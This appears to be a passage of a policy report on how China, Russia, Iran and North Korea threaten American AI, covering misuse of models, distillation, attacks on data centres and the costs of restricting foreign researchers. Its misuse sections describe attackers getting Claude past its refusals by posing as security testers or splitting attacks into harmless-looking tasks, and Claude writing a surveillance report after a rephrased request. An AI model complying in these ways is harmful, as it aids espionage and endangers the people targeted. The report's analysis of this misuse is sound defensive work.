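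This kind of threat is misuse, in which the operator uses the model much as any customer would, but to attack someone else, and doesn't target the developer's weights, secrets or buildings. It is still a risk to American technology, because it turns a product against the country that made it and gives governments a reason to limit who may use it. *Sovereign by necessity* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026) describes how far such limits can go. In June 2026 the Commerce Department required Anthropic to get a licence before giving any foreigner access to its two most advanced models. Anthropic couldn't quickly tell foreign users from American ones, so it switched the models off for everyone. The reported reason for the requirement was the models' skill at hacking, not a particular attack by a foreign state.

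### The espionage campaign of 2025

In mid-September 2025 Anthropic detected hackers using Claude to break into other organisations. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (November 2025) attributed the operation to a Chinese state-sponsored group. The hackers targeted about 30 organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies, and broke into a handful.

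The attackers used Claude Code, which can run commands as well as write them. Claude is trained to refuse to help with cyberattacks, so they told it that they worked for legitimate security firms and were testing clients' defences. Their own software split each attack into small tasks that looked harmless on their own, and gave the tasks to several copies of Claude. The copies mapped networks, looked for weaknesses, tried stolen passwords and sorted stolen data by its intelligence value.

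Anthropic estimates that Claude did 80 to 90% of the tactical work. People chose the targets and approved the move from scouting to breaking in, the use of stolen passwords to go deeper, and the final choice of what to take. In one example, Claude spent one to four hours finding and exploiting a flaw, while a person spent two to ten minutes reviewing the results and giving approval. The percentage is based on the pace and volume of requests, so it measures how much work Claude did, not how important that work was. Someone who picks a ministry to target and decides which files to keep makes most of the decisions that matter to a spy service, even though this takes little work.

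Some security researchers were sceptical because Anthropic had published no technical traces, such as network addresses, that would let others check its account. The report also doesn't explain what connects the hackers to the Chinese state. Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, accused AI companies of using dubious studies to get open models regulated out of existence. Other analysts accepted the account but were less impressed by the hacking. Woodward and Rogoyski summarise their view as being that the tools were unsophisticated and mostly free, and that the coordination and volume were new. Claude also reported having passwords that didn't work and presented public information as important discoveries, so the hackers had to check its results.

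As with distillation, Anthropic's logs are better evidence of what happened than of who was behind it. The company's account reflects poorly on its safeguards, but it also advertises the power of its model. Anthropic has since published technical traces for several newer cases, which partly answers the complaint.

### A criminal mistaken for a state

Accounts of a case can change as they pass from a developer to officials and then to the press. In March 2026, Defense One reported on testimony by Gabbard, the Director of National Intelligence, about an extortion campaign in August 2025. The article described the campaign as China-run and said the perpetrators had used "an AI tool" against governments, health care, emergency services and religious institutions, but the testimony it quoted did not mention China.

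The victims match those in a case Anthropic published in August 2025. The company said a cybercriminal had used Claude Code to steal data from at least 17 organisations and sometimes demanded more than $500,000 to keep it private. It did not attribute the campaign to any state. According to The Day After AI's *Anthropic Report Highlights AI Misuse in Cyber Extortion, Fraud and Ransomware* (2025), the same publication covered criminals, North Koreans and a Chinese-linked group, which may be how the cases became confused. Unless the intelligence agencies have unreleased evidence, the extortion campaign should count as crime.

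An operator's language is weak evidence of who employs them. OpenAI's *Cyber Operation* (2025) describes Russian speakers who used ChatGPT to develop malware. Because they posted evidence of their work in a Telegram channel for Russian-speaking criminal groups, OpenAI concluded that they were probably criminals. An AI developer that looked only at their language and software might have blamed the Russian government.

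### What operators from each state ask for

OpenAI, Google, Microsoft and Anthropic all publish reports on misuse. The reports cover cases the companies consider notable, so they are better evidence of what operators try than of how often they try it. The largest count, in *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026), covers 832 accounts that Anthropic had banned for malicious hacking between March 2025 and March 2026, but it doesn't separate states from criminals. About 560 of the accounts, or 67.3%, had used AI to make malware or other attack tools, according to Mishcon de Reya's *Anthropic's first year of AI Threat Intelligence rewrites the attacker risk model* (2026).

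| State | Prominent uses in the reports | An example from 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| China | Finding software flaws, monitoring dissidents and minorities, propaganda | One group targeted about 50 organisations |
| Russia | Spying on Ukraine and its supporters, producing state media | One group targeted more than 20 organisations |
| Iran | Monitoring Iranians, planning propaganda, researching Israeli and American targets | One unit analysed 155,216 tweets and named 39 opposition accounts |
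| North Korea | Getting jobs under false names, testing known software flaws | One group sent thousands of prompts about known flaws |

Chinese operators use American models for the widest range of tasks. In 2025 some used ChatGPT for phishing, sending messages that trick people into giving up passwords or installing malware. Their targets included Taiwan's chip industry, according to OpenAI (2025). By 2026 Chinese police and security offices were also using Claude for routine surveillance. One local state security bureau produced daily briefings on dissidents abroad, wrote a manual so that colleagues could do the same, and asked Claude for the route of a pro-democracy march in Vancouver. In another case, someone who spoke no Arabic used Claude to write to people in Syria in the local dialect and offer them money for information about Uyghur fighters. Anthropic thinks, with low confidence,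 that this person was a contractor for Chinese state security.

Two Chinese propaganda campaigns concerned American AI itself. OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026) says that operators in the first posed as ordinary Americans and complained that AI data centres were raising their electricity bills. They probably worked for a private Chinese company with provincial governments as clients. The second campaign attacked American tariffs and technology policy, and accounts connected to it also falsely claimed that ChatGPT users' data had been compromised. Most posts got little or no response, and OpenAI put the activity in the lowest of six categories for how far propaganda spreads.

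OpenAI needs many data centres, so it has an interest in linking opponents of data centres to Beijing. But it acknowledged that public worries about electricity prices are real and that the campaign did not appear to have changed anyone's mind. The case is evidence that some Chinese operators see American data centres as a useful subject for propaganda, but it does not show whether the complaints are correct.

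Axios' *Chinese law enforcement tried using ChatGPT to discredit Japan's PM, OpenAI says* (2026) reported that in an earlier operation, a person linked to Chinese law enforcement had tried to use the chatbot to undermine support for Japan's prime minister. Ben Nimmo, who leads OpenAI's investigations of these operations, called them "large scale, resource intensive and sustained".

Russian operators concentrate on Ukraine. Anthropic found a Russian-speaking group whose activity fits public reporting on Midnight Blizzard, Microsoft's name for the hackers from Russia's foreign intelligence service who read its executives' email. The group targeted ministries, embassies and drone makers, mostly in Ukraine and elsewhere in Europe. It copied the mailboxes of at least two companies that make drone parts and spent several days figuring out how a stolen drone vision system worked. It also took more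 than 300,000 national identity records from a government technology authority in North Africa.

In propaganda, Russians mostly use American models to do editorial work cheaply. A former editor-in-chief of Sputnik Moldova, a Russian state outlet, had Claude turn local news and opposition posts into Russian-language articles. Another user, in the Central African Republic, used Claude to produce scripts for a radio station founded by the Wagner Group, a Russian mercenary organisation. The same user had Claude write employment contracts requiring loyalty to Russia and score the staff's articles to help decide whom to dismiss.

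Iranian operators direct much of their effort at other Iranians. Two linked units that Anthropic associated with paramilitary and domestic security agencies used Claude to build surveillance tools, including a browser extension that secretly collected people's social media identities. Three propaganda operations, each tied to a state institution, planned campaigns in up to 20 languages. During the war with the United States and Israel, one of the operations attributed false claims to American research organisations such as RAND and Brookings. Iranian government hackers have also used AI to find targets' official email addresses, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Nation-State Hackers Embrace Gemini AI for Malicious Campaigns, Google Finds*.

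North Koreans use AI for the false employment scheme described earlier, but also for more technical work. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) reported that APT45, a North Korean group, sent thousands of repetitive prompts to analyse known software flaws and test methods of exploiting them. Google thought this gave the group more working attacks than it could practically have managed without AI.

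### What changed between 2025 and late 2026

OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (October 2025) reported that most of the operators the company caught were adding AI to their existing routines. The espionage campaign that Anthropic disclosed a month later was unusual because the model did most of the hacking itself. By September 2026, Anthropic was reporting that state spies, criminals and a lone political activist used models in the same way.

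Hackers have long had to rewrite their malware whenever security companies learned to recognise it, which took time. The Russian espionage group set up AI agents to watch for detection and rewrite its malware until security products missed it again. People stepped in mainly to adjust the agents' instructions. If this works reliably, identifying a piece of malware will no longer slow an attacker down much, and defenders will have to look for suspicious behaviour instead.

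Propaganda has changed less than hacking. Operators now save instructions, banned words and approved sources in files that the model reads at the start of each session, which lets one person produce a steady stream of material. They are also producing more of it. Microsoft counted more than 200 instances of foreign adversaries using AI to create fake content in July 2025, over twice as many as in July 2024, the Associated Press reported. The count doesn't measure how many people believed the content.

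### What developers can't see

A developer sees only what people do with its own models. Operators often use different models at different stages of an operation, according to OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026), so each company may see only part of it. Anthropic's September 2026 report describes no North Korean hacking, although Google had found a lot of it four months earlier. An operator who uses a stolen customer account is even harder to spot, because the activity appears to come from the customer.

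The published cases probably also over-represent careless people. Anthropic blocks access from Iran, so the Iranian propagandists hid their location and used foreign phone numbers, but they repeatedly told Claude where they worked and what their jobs were. A more disciplined operation would be harder to detect and much harder to attribute.

Refusing malicious requests doesn't always stop the users who make them. Claude refused nine out of ten openly malicious requests from an Iranian malware developer, but its safeguards were less consistent when the developer split the work into smaller pieces. In one Chinese case, Claude refused to write a police report on potential troublemakers, then produced a version naming ten private citizens after the user rephrased the request.

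An operator who loses access to a hosted American model can switch to an open-weight model, which nobody can withdraw or monitor from outside. The same would be true of a stolen copy of an American model. Some operators already use both hosted and open-weight models. A Chinese military researcher built software for choosing which air defences to attack, with targets in Taiwan as its default scenario, and connected it to a model running on an internal network. OpenAI says that China's strategy for "cyber special operations" emphasises Chinese open-weight models, but it couldn't tell why the operators in its June report had chosen ChatGPT.

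One likely reason these states use American models is that they are better at hacking. Woodward and Rogoyski describe a July 2026 assessment in which British and American government testers compared Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot, with leading American models. On a simulated company network, Kimi K3 completed an average of 17 of the 32 steps in the attack and finished once in ten attempts. The leading American models averaged 28.5 steps, and the strongest finished six or seven times in ten. In a separate test of 41 flaws in a web browser's code, Kimi K3 never gained full control, while the best American models did so for about 20.

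A state that lost access to American models in mid-2026 would therefore have lost some hacking ability. But the loss would have been smaller than the scores suggest, because the testers had switched off safeguards that ordinary customers of the American models face. Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting the attacks. Limiting access is most useful while the gap is wide, and Woodward and Rogoyski judge that it is narrowing.

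### Whether AI only speeds up old methods

OpenAI said in October 2025 that most bad actors were using AI to speed up old methods and were not gaining new abilities to attack (MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East, *OpenAI Bans Accounts Tied To China, Russia, North Korea*). By February 2026, Google's researchers likewise had not yet seen state hackers achieve breakthroughs that changed the overall threat (Frontier Enterprise, *Chinese, Iranian hackers keep using AI to boost activities, says Google*).

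Much of the evidence since then supports them. Anthropic's September 2026 cases mostly involved stolen passwords, phishing and unpatched software, and the company says that none depended on an entirely new technique. Organisations with good basic security therefore remain difficult targets.

The main evidence against the claim concerns zero-days, which are flaws that the software's maker doesn't yet know about. Finding them used to take rare skill. In May 2026 Google Threat Intelligence Group reported the first zero-day attack program that it believed was developed with AI. Given a valid password, the program could get past the second step of a login, such as a code sent to a phone, on a popular tool for managing computers. Criminals planned to use it on a large scale, and Google may have stopped them by finding it first.

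Google inferred AI's role mainly from the program's style, which included textbook-like explanations and an invented severity score. This style is good evidence that a model wrote the program but weaker evidence that a model found the flaw, since a person could have found it and asked a model for help with the code. Google also argued that the flaw was a logic error, a kind of mistake that models are good at noticing and traditional scanning tools often miss.

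The Chinese group in the table is a stronger example because Anthropic could see the work in progress. The group had Claude repeatedly examine the software inside network equipment, suggest possible flaws, write programs to exploit them and test those programs on laboratory copies. One such process produced more than a dozen possible zero-days in a month. Some may have been false alarms, but the group confirmed several previously unknown flaws in a major security product. It also tried to exploit flaws in network and security equipment belonging to several governments.

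Two of the group's members were undergraduates at a university in Hunan. Anthropic calls the operation espionage but doesn't connect it to a particular government body, and the group's hands-on intrusions were mainly against victims inside China. The group may have been working for the state, hoping to sell to it, or practising for a job. Students could now do work that recently required a specialist team. CyberScoop summarised the wider report as showing that AI has removed the skill advantage state hackers had over lone criminals. States still have other advantages, including intercepted communications, human agents and protection from arrest.

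The misuse in these cases also falls short of what the best models can do. Apart from one case of distillation, none of the cases in Anthropic's report involved Claude Fable or Mythos, its most capable models. Woodward and Rogoyski note that a preview of Anthropic's most advanced model independently found critical flaws in every major operating system and web browser.

OpenAI's claim was therefore reasonable for most operators in 2025 but is now out of date for hacking. Speed also matters more than the word "only" implies. In March 2026 Britain's National Cyber Security Centre put the cost of one full AI attempt on a simulated company network at about £65. At that price, trying 30 organisations would cost less than £2,000, so a spy service would have little reason to choose between them. No public model had completed the simulation at the time, and the agency found AI attacks fairly easy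 to detect, which helps defenders somewhat for now.

The claim is still well supported for propaganda. Google found in May 2026 that AI had not given propagandists any breakthrough abilities, and most of the material Anthropic discovered attracted few real readers. The Central African radio scripts were an exception because a station broadcast them every day to its existing audience.

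## How the four threats compare and how far they combine

Operators in all four states misuse American models, but the states differ in most other ways that matter for protecting American AI. In the table, "public evidence" means only evidence of harm to American AI companies, their products or their equipment.

| | China | Russia | Iran | North Korea |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Main aim | Overtake the United States in AI | Gather intelligence and spread propaganda | Retaliate for military strikes | Earn money |
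| Main method | Distillation and evasion of chip controls | Hacking, and false articles that chatbots repeat | Drones and missiles | False employment and cryptocurrency theft |
| Asset at risk | Models' abilities, research secrets, computing power | Staff email, source code, accuracy of chatbots' answers | Data centres within range | Wages and employees' access |
| Public evidence | Strong for distillation and smuggling, none for stolen weights | Strong for one intrusion at Microsoft, mixed for propaganda | Strong for the March attacks, weaker for later ones | Strong for the employment scheme, very weak for AI developers |
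| What it could lose if caught | Trade, foreign investment, access to chips | Little, except hope of sanctions relief | Little in wartime, a ceasefire otherwise | Little, except some jobs and accounts |
| What might deter it | Penalties on companies that benefit | Perhaps the prospect of sanctions relief | An end to the fighting | Lower profits |

The table doesn't list theft of model weights among China's main methods because no public case supports including it. If a secret theft became public, China's column would change a lot.

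The threat of punishment deters only those who expect to be caught and have something to lose. China has the most to lose, since its economy relies on foreign trade and its AI companies still want foreign chips. But Beijing may not have ordered what the companies did, and other industries would suffer most from a trade dispute. Penalties on the companies, such as losing investors or rented chips, would probably deter them more than pressure on their government.

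Russia is already under heavy sanctions, so another round would do little more damage. In March Gabbard told Congress that American-led talks between Moscow and Kyiv were continuing. The hope of sanctions relief may give Russia some reason for restraint, but it is unlikely to make Russia give up ordinary espionage, which most large states practise and expect from one another.

Iran's attacks on data centres stopped when the fighting did and resumed when it restarted, after the two governments failed to turn a memorandum of 17 June into a lasting settlement. This is only one war, but it suggests that peace would protect data centres better than threats of punishment, since Iran was already being punished.

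Of the four countries, North Korea has the least to lose. The U.S. Intelligence Community judges that trade, arms sales to Russia and hacking have raised its foreign income to the highest level since before the extensive sanctions of 2018. Prosecutors have reached only a small part of its false employment scheme. Making the scheme less profitable, for example by screening job applicants and freezing stolen funds, looks more promising than punishing the regime again.

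### Sorting by state or by method

Sorting threats by state helps a government decide whom to sanction or negotiate with, but it is less useful to a company deciding what to protect.

A private Chinese company could break Anthropic's terms of use to train a competing model without having spies on Anthropic's staff. Anthropic might look for spies anyway if it thinks of this mainly as a Chinese threat. If it thinks of it as distillation, it will check accounts and look for suspicious patterns of questions, and those checks work equally well on a company from any other country.

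A North Korean programmer who takes a job for the salary might come across an unpublished training method in a shared folder. Going by the table, the employer's main risk is losing the wages it pays, but the method could be worth far more. Measures that would have made Linwei Ding's theft harder would also help against this programmer. The programmer's nationality matters more after the theft, when the employer has to guess whether to expect a ransom demand or a rival start-up.

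Sorting threats by state would be most misleading for a Russian intrusion like the one at Microsoft, which began as ordinary espionage and later reached source code. A spy service may need months to get into a well-defended network, but it can change what it wants there in a day. An AI developer should therefore plan for what an intruder could reach, whatever the intruder came for. RAND's security levels already take this approach by classifying attackers by resources rather than country.

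Knowing which country a hacker comes from also reveals little about who is responsible for an attack. CSIS's *Understanding Russia-Iran Collaboration in Cyberspace* points out that a "Russian hacker" may be an intelligence officer, a criminal with ties to the security service, an independent criminal or a nationalist volunteer. Iran has a similar mix, as well as hackers who oppose the regime and attack its institutions.

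Some cases don't fit well in either system. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that Chinese companies, some with links to the Chinese military, were using AI and publicly available data to sell information about American forces during the war with Iran. Beijing meanwhile tried to distance itself from the war. The sellers were private Chinese companies, and Iran stood to benefit. But they took nothing from American AI developers, so better security at those developers would not have stopped them.

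Sorting threats by state works better than sorting by method for physical attack, because the danger depends mostly on where a building is and whether nearby countries are at war. Deterrence also requires sorting by state, because it has to be aimed at a particular state. A developer can mostly plan by method, but a government has to consider both method and state.

### Which threat is greatest

China poses the greatest threat of a lasting loss of American advantage. It is the only one of the four whose companies can use American methods and the answers of American models to build models close to the frontier, and the United States can't take that knowledge back. Iran has done the most confirmed physical damage, since it is the only one known to have put American data centres out of service.

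How the four countries rank can depend as much on which victims are counted as on which harm is measured. North Korea ranks first by money taken because of its cryptocurrency thefts, but it would rank much lower if only thefts from AI developers counted, since hardly any of the money is known to have come from them.

Ranking the threats by confirmed losses alone treats the cost of unconfirmed threats as zero, so it also gives a different order from ranking them by expected losses. Suppose, for illustration, that the theft of a model's weights would cost its developer $5 billion and has a 2% chance of happening in a given year. The expected loss would be $100 million a year, almost four times the $26 million involved in the five prosecutions of North Korean workers and their helpers, even though nobody has publicly confirmed such a theft.

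Russia is the hardest of the four to rank because there is little public evidence of it targeting AI developers, yet the U.S. Intelligence Community credits both Russia and China with "premier cyber attack capabilities". Skilled hackers are harder to catch and may get someone else blamed. CSIS notes that Turla, a Russian group, once took over Iranian spying infrastructure and ran its own operations while posing as Iranian.

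The thin record could also mean that Russia isn't very interested. It has too few chips to make full use of stolen training methods, and its spies have a war in Ukraine to support. Russia probably ranks second in hacking ability, but it ranks well below China in confirmed harm to AI developers.

### Whether the four act together

American intelligence agencies judged in March 2026 that the four states cooperate selectively and mostly in pairs, and that the idea of "adversary alignment" overstates how deep the cooperation goes. Diverging interests and fear of confronting the United States directly limit their cooperation. The agencies still think it makes each state more dangerous. Chinese trade has helped Russia and Iran withstand sanctions, and Iran and North Korea have given Russia military support.

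*Axis of Aggressors*, a book by Bowman, Dezenski and Montgomery (2026) for the Foundation for Defense of Democracies (FDD), argues that the cooperation is much more serious. It counts 616 instances of security cooperation among the four countries between 2019 and 2025, including arms transfers, intelligence sharing and joint exercises. That is an average of 88 a year, or about 15 for each of the six possible pairs. In that total, a visit by a military delegation counts the same as North Korea's decision to send more than 11,000 troops to Russia. The troops are much better evidence of serious cooperation than the total, because governments don't risk their soldiers' lives for a partnership that exists only in name.

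Bowman and colleagues acknowledge that some of the cooperation is little more than rhetoric. Their most striking examples also involve two states at a time, which fits the agencies' description. *What the 2026 Intelligence Assessment Gets Right—and Wrong* (Montgomery and Yang, 2026) also criticises the agencies for underestimating America's adversaries, but it isn't fully independent of the book because Montgomery contributed to both.

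Other sources are also divided over how closely the four work together. The Carnegie Endowment (2024), a Washington think tank, concluded that the four posed threats "largely independent of one another". Kendall-Taylor (2025) told a congressional commission that their cooperation was likely to be deeper and more durable than many analysts assumed. The Economist warned in November 2026 that their ties were deepening despite tensions, according to The New Voice of Ukraine's *A new 'axis of evil'*.

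The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's *Axis of Autocracy* (2025) says that each state remains free to refuse to help the others, as China and Russia did when the United States struck Iranian nuclear facilities in June 2025. But it also describes China as a hub for evading sanctions and export controls. A Chinese broker who has learned to hide shipments to Russia can use the same front companies and banks for Iran. Russia and Iran then benefit from each other's business without having made an agreement.

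The agencies finished their assessment early in the war with Iran, and events since then count somewhat against it. Bowman and colleagues report that China launched a surveillance satellite and transferred control of it to Iran, which reportedly used it to target American bases. CSIS says that Russia shared intelligence with Iran, which purportedly led to the targeting of American soldiers. This is considerably more help than Iran received in 2025.

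Even so, the cooperation looks more like a set of growing partnerships than an alliance. CSIS's *Adversaries and the Future of Competition* outlines three possible futures for the four countries: weaker engagement, deeper ties between pairs, or a multilateral alliance. Most of the recent evidence fits deeper ties between pairs.

Public evidence of cooperation is especially thin in hacking. CSIS traces claims of joint Russian and Iranian operations in 2026 to an unverified Ukrainian intelligence assessment, which described volunteer groups in contact over Telegram. Two such groups can publicise the same target without either government planning it. The Turla episode also gives each government reason to fear that tools it shares will be copied or used against it.

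### Technology that has changed hands

Drones are the clearest case of technology moving among three of the four countries. Iran supplied Russia with Shahed drones for the war in Ukraine, and nearly 90% of the production then moved to Russia, according to the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission. Investigators found Chinese microchips, antennas and other parts in the Russian-made versions.

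The Nvidia module that Ukraine reported finding in a Russian drone in 2025 was in one of these improved Shaheds. Recorded Future's *AI Has Enhanced Iran’s Asymmetric Playbook During the 2026 Conflict* explains that the module worked with a thermal camera to identify targets without satellite navigation. Recorded Future also cites press reports that Russia has since sent Iran improved drone parts and tactical advice.

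North Korea may be the next country to make Shahed-type drones. Ukraine's military intelligence chief, quoted in Euromaidan Press' *Russia just gave North Korea the blueprint for Iran’s long-range killer drones*, said that Russia had agreed to help it start making them at home. 38 North's *Alabuga* (2025) says North Korea is likely to send technicians as well as labourers to Russia's drone factory. Ukrainian intelligence says a North Korean arms exporter is recruiting the workers, and 38 North says this exporter has links to Iranian defence companies.

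The exchange matters for American AI because Shahed drones hit Amazon's data centres. However, Recorded Future found no public evidence that the drones Iran used in 2026 contained AI, and Russia's improvements may have played no part in those attacks. North Korea's claims are also doubtful. Bruce Bennett, a RAND analyst quoted in The Korea Daily's *Not just nukes*, said it was unclear how far AI, rather than people, had flown the drones North Korea tested.

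A better-documented transfer of AI itself involves surveillance technology. Leaked company records described by Recorded Future indicate that a Russian firm licensed its FindFace facial recognition system to an Iranian start-up in 2019. A company headed by a member of the Revolutionary Guard later distributed the licences within Iran. The system helps Iran's government watch its own people, but the deal took nothing from American developers.

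Joint research is more modest than official statements suggest. In May 2026 Skoltech (2026), a Russian university, announced an AI laboratory with a university in Qingdao. Its stated aims include technology transfer, but it will work on industrial problems such as factory equipment and synthetic rubber chemistry, not on frontier models. In February 2025 Russia's Sberbank announced plans for joint AI research with Chinese scientists. The Jakarta Post (2025) noted that little was publicly known about the depth of such cooperation.

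Russian developers also worry about depending on China. *Russia Identifies Three Key Areas of Cooperation with China on AI* (2026), from the Russian industry group AI Alliance, reports that in July 2026 a senior Sberbank executive named education, regulation, and technology for cybersecurity and smart cities as areas for cooperation. He added that restrictions on access to Chinese models confirmed that the alliance's members had been right to build their own from scratch. Companies would have less reason to pay for this if they expected to receive China's best models.

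There is less evidence on chips. *China's top chipmaker has supplied chipmaking tech to Iran military* (Holland and Alper, 2026) cites two unnamed American officials who said that the Chinese company SMIC had been sending chipmaking tools to Iran for about a year. One said that the help "almost certainly" included training. The officials spoke during a war with Iran, offered no documents, and did not say whether the tools were American. Such tools might help Iran make simple chips for weapons, but they wouldn't enable it to train a frontier model. China is short of advanced AI chips itself, so it has little reason to resell many to the other three.

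Open-weight models are much easier to pass on than chips. In July 2025, Ukraine's computer emergency team found an information-stealing program in phishing emails to Ukrainian officials. Most malware carries its commands with it, but this program, according to Google, sends a written request over the internet to Qwen2.5-Coder, an Alibaba model, which writes the Windows commands. MITRE ATT&CK's *LAMEHUG* (2026), an entry in a public catalogue of hacking methods, attributes the program to APT28, a group of Russian military hackers. AI Incident Database's *APT28* describes the confidence in that attribution as moderate.

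This is good evidence that Russian hackers probably used a Chinese model, but not that China helped them. Alibaba had released the model publicly, and the program reached it through the website of Hugging Face, an American company. An industry expert told Fortune (2026) that Iran could download models such as DeepSeek's, but this doesn't show that it has done so. North Korea could also download them, although the cases described in the previous section involved American models.

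### If one state steals a model and another obtains it

Sharing a stolen model would take only a file transfer, and the recipient could run a copy on a single powerful server. Such sharing matters most for the states least able to steal a model themselves.

As an invented example, suppose that in a given year China has a 10% chance of stealing a particular model, Russia 5%, North Korea 2% and Iran 1%, and that their attempts are independent. If any successful thief always shares the model with the others, each country's chance of getting it becomes 1 − (0.90 × 0.95 × 0.98 × 0.99), or about 17%. Iran gains more from this than China does, because it started at 1% and China at 10%. If each of the other three would share with Iran only one time in five, Iran's chance is about 4%, so even occasional sharing could matter more to Iran than its own hacking.

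A state that stole the model would have good reasons not to share it. Every extra copy makes discovery more likely, and the recipient could use the model's hacking capabilities against the state that supplied it. North Korea might sell anyway because it needs money. It would be safer for China to run the model on its own chips and let a partner send it questions, because China could then cut off access. A partner might also steal a copy, much as Turla took over Iran's infrastructure.

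Research secrets would probably spread less. Russia, Iran and North Korea lack the chips to use most of them to build a frontier model, so China would gain the most from keeping them.

A second owner would also make attribution and deterrence harder. If an American developer recognised its model in an Iranian attack, it would know that Iran had access to the model, but not who had stolen it. A state with a lot to lose could steal a model and leave the most provocative uses to a state with little to lose. Washington might then punish Iran for the attack while the thief kept the weights and escaped blame.

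Some of the abilities of American models may already be spreading without any secret deal among the four countries. If the accusations of distillation are right, Chinese companies have trained models partly on answers from Claude and GPT. When they publish such a model's weights, hackers in Russia, Iran and North Korea can download them.

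## What protection costs in people and open research

When a developer publishes a model or a method, adversaries can use it too. A foreign government may also try to recruit any employee who has family or ambitions in its country. Restricting publication and hiring would reduce both risks. But American AI depends on open research and on people born abroad, so a badly chosen restriction can harm it more than the spying would.

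The transformer, the design behind most frontier language models, shows American AI's dependence on both foreign-born researchers and open research. Eight Google researchers, most of them born outside the United States, published it in 2017. It uses shortcut connections between layers, a technique that four researchers at Microsoft's Beijing laboratory published in 2015.

### Where the researchers come from

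Leading American developers don't publish how many of their researchers were born or trained in China. The best substitute is a count of people who write papers for NeurIPS, one of the main AI conferences. Ma and Yang's *Who's Ahead in the Global AI Talent Race?*, for the Carnegie Endowment, traced more than 10,000 researchers with papers at the 2025 conference and classified each one's origin by where they earned their first degree.

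| | 2022 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Authors with a first degree from China | 46% | 57% |
| Authors working in the United States | 46% | 34% |
| Authors working in China | 27% | 41% |
| Chinese-trained authors who work in China | 57% | 69% |
| Chinese-trained authors in the United States for each American-trained author in China | 46 | 30 |

Chinese-trained researchers rose from 46% of all authors in 2022 to 57% in 2025, while the proportion of them working outside China fell from 43% to 31%. Those working outside China therefore fell only slightly as a share of all authors, from about 20% to 18%. All the growth in the Chinese-trained share came from researchers working in China.

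In 2022, nearly 40% of top AI researchers at American institutions had a first degree from China, according to VnExpress' *How Chinese graduates fuel US dominance in AI*. Ma and Yang found that the share rose by four percentage points by 2025, which would put it a little above 40% if the two samples are comparable. Frontier developers may differ from this average, since they publish only some of their work. All 11 researchers Meta named when it announced its Superintelligence Lab in June 2025 were immigrants, and seven were born in China, according to *In the AI race, Chinese talent still drives American research* (Metz and Tan, 2025). This suggests how many top researchers a ban on Chinese-born staff could exclude, although a hand-picked team isn't a representative sample.

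Few Chinese researchers in the United States seem to be leaving. Of 100 top-tier Chinese AI researchers who worked at American universities or companies in 2019, 87 were still doing so in 2025, according to a New York Times article that Low (2025) republished. The Carnegie Endowment warned in 2025 that the United States might be becoming less able to attract new ones. Across all sciences, the number of Chinese scientists returning to China each year rose from 31 in 2004 to 1,409 in 2022, according to the Stanford Center on China's Economy and Institutions' *China's Scientific Rise Is Increasingly Fueled by Scientists Coming Home* (2026). Part of that increase must come from the growing number of Chinese scientists abroad.

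American policy on foreign researchers has been inconsistent. *In race with US, China struggles to recruit foreign AI researchers* (The Straits Times, 2026) reports that the Trump administration made it harder for companies to hire them, while China introduced a visa for scientists and offered large grants. In August 2026, however, a White House strategy called for attracting and keeping top foreign talent. Graham's *White House S&T strategy calls for new approaches to safeguard US research* (2026) points out that the 2025 National Security Strategy had said global talent "undercuts American workers".

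Keeping Chinese students out would also hold China back less than it once might have. *US chases AI talent abroad as China strengthens its homegrown pipeline* (Hsiao, 2026) describes a Hoover Institution and Stanford study that found China now produces frontier researchers who have never trained, worked or published abroad. A student the United States turns away can get a good education and a good job in Beijing.

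### The China Initiative

The Justice Department has already tried a broad campaign against Chinese espionage in research. Attorney General Jeff Sessions launched the China Initiative in November 2018 to prioritize cases of trade secret theft, hacking and economic espionage linked to China. The department also told prosecutors to look for "non-traditional collectors", such as university researchers whom China had persuaded to pass on technology.

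The Justice Department never defined which cases belonged to its China Initiative. In December 2021 MIT Technology Review counted 77 cases, with more than 150 defendants. Only about a quarter of the defendants had pleaded guilty or been convicted at trial, though many of the others were abroad or still awaiting trial. The magazine also found that the initiative had shifted towards "research integrity" cases, which were mostly about whether scientists had told American funders about their jobs and grants in China.

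| Defendant | Main accusation | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Xu Yanjun, Chinese intelligence officer | Trying to steal aircraft engine secrets | Guilty in 2021; 20 years in prison |
| Charles Lieber, Harvard chemist | Lying about a Chinese talent programme; tax offences | Guilty in 2021; two days in jail, six months' house arrest |
| Anming Hu, University of Tennessee engineer | Hiding a Chinese university post from NASA | Hung jury, then acquittal by the judge in 2021 |
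| Gang Chen, MIT engineer | Leaving Chinese ties out of a grant application | Prosecutors dropped the case in January 2022 |
| Feng Tao, University of Kansas chemist | Hiding a Chinese university post | Guilty on four counts in 2022; judges had thrown out all four by July 2024 |

Xu's case fits the initiative's stated purpose. Prosecutors charged the four professors over their disclosures and charged none of them with stealing secrets. Funders need honest answers because they can't judge a conflict of interest they don't know about. But they can usually deal with an omission on a form by asking for a correction or withdrawing the grant.

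Nearly 90% of the defendants were of Chinese heritage, and critics accused the department of ethnic bias. That percentage alone doesn't show whether the department was biased, because Beijing's recruiters often approach people of Chinese descent. A better test is whether prosecutors charged people of Chinese descent on weaker evidence than others. The lawyer Andrew Kim studied economic espionage cases from 1997 to 2015, before the initiative, and found that defendants with Asian names were about twice as likely as those with Western names never to be proved guilty of spying or another serious crime. This is consistent with prosecutors charging them on weaker evidence, though the study covered fewer than 200 defendants.

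Matthew Olsen, the assistant attorney general who reviewed the initiative, ended it in February 2022. He said he had found no sign of bias and that real security concerns had driven the department's decisions. But he accepted that grouping the cases under one country's name had created a harmful perception that the department treated people with ties to China differently. The department continued to prosecute Chinese espionage, and Olsen promised closer supervision of cases against academics.

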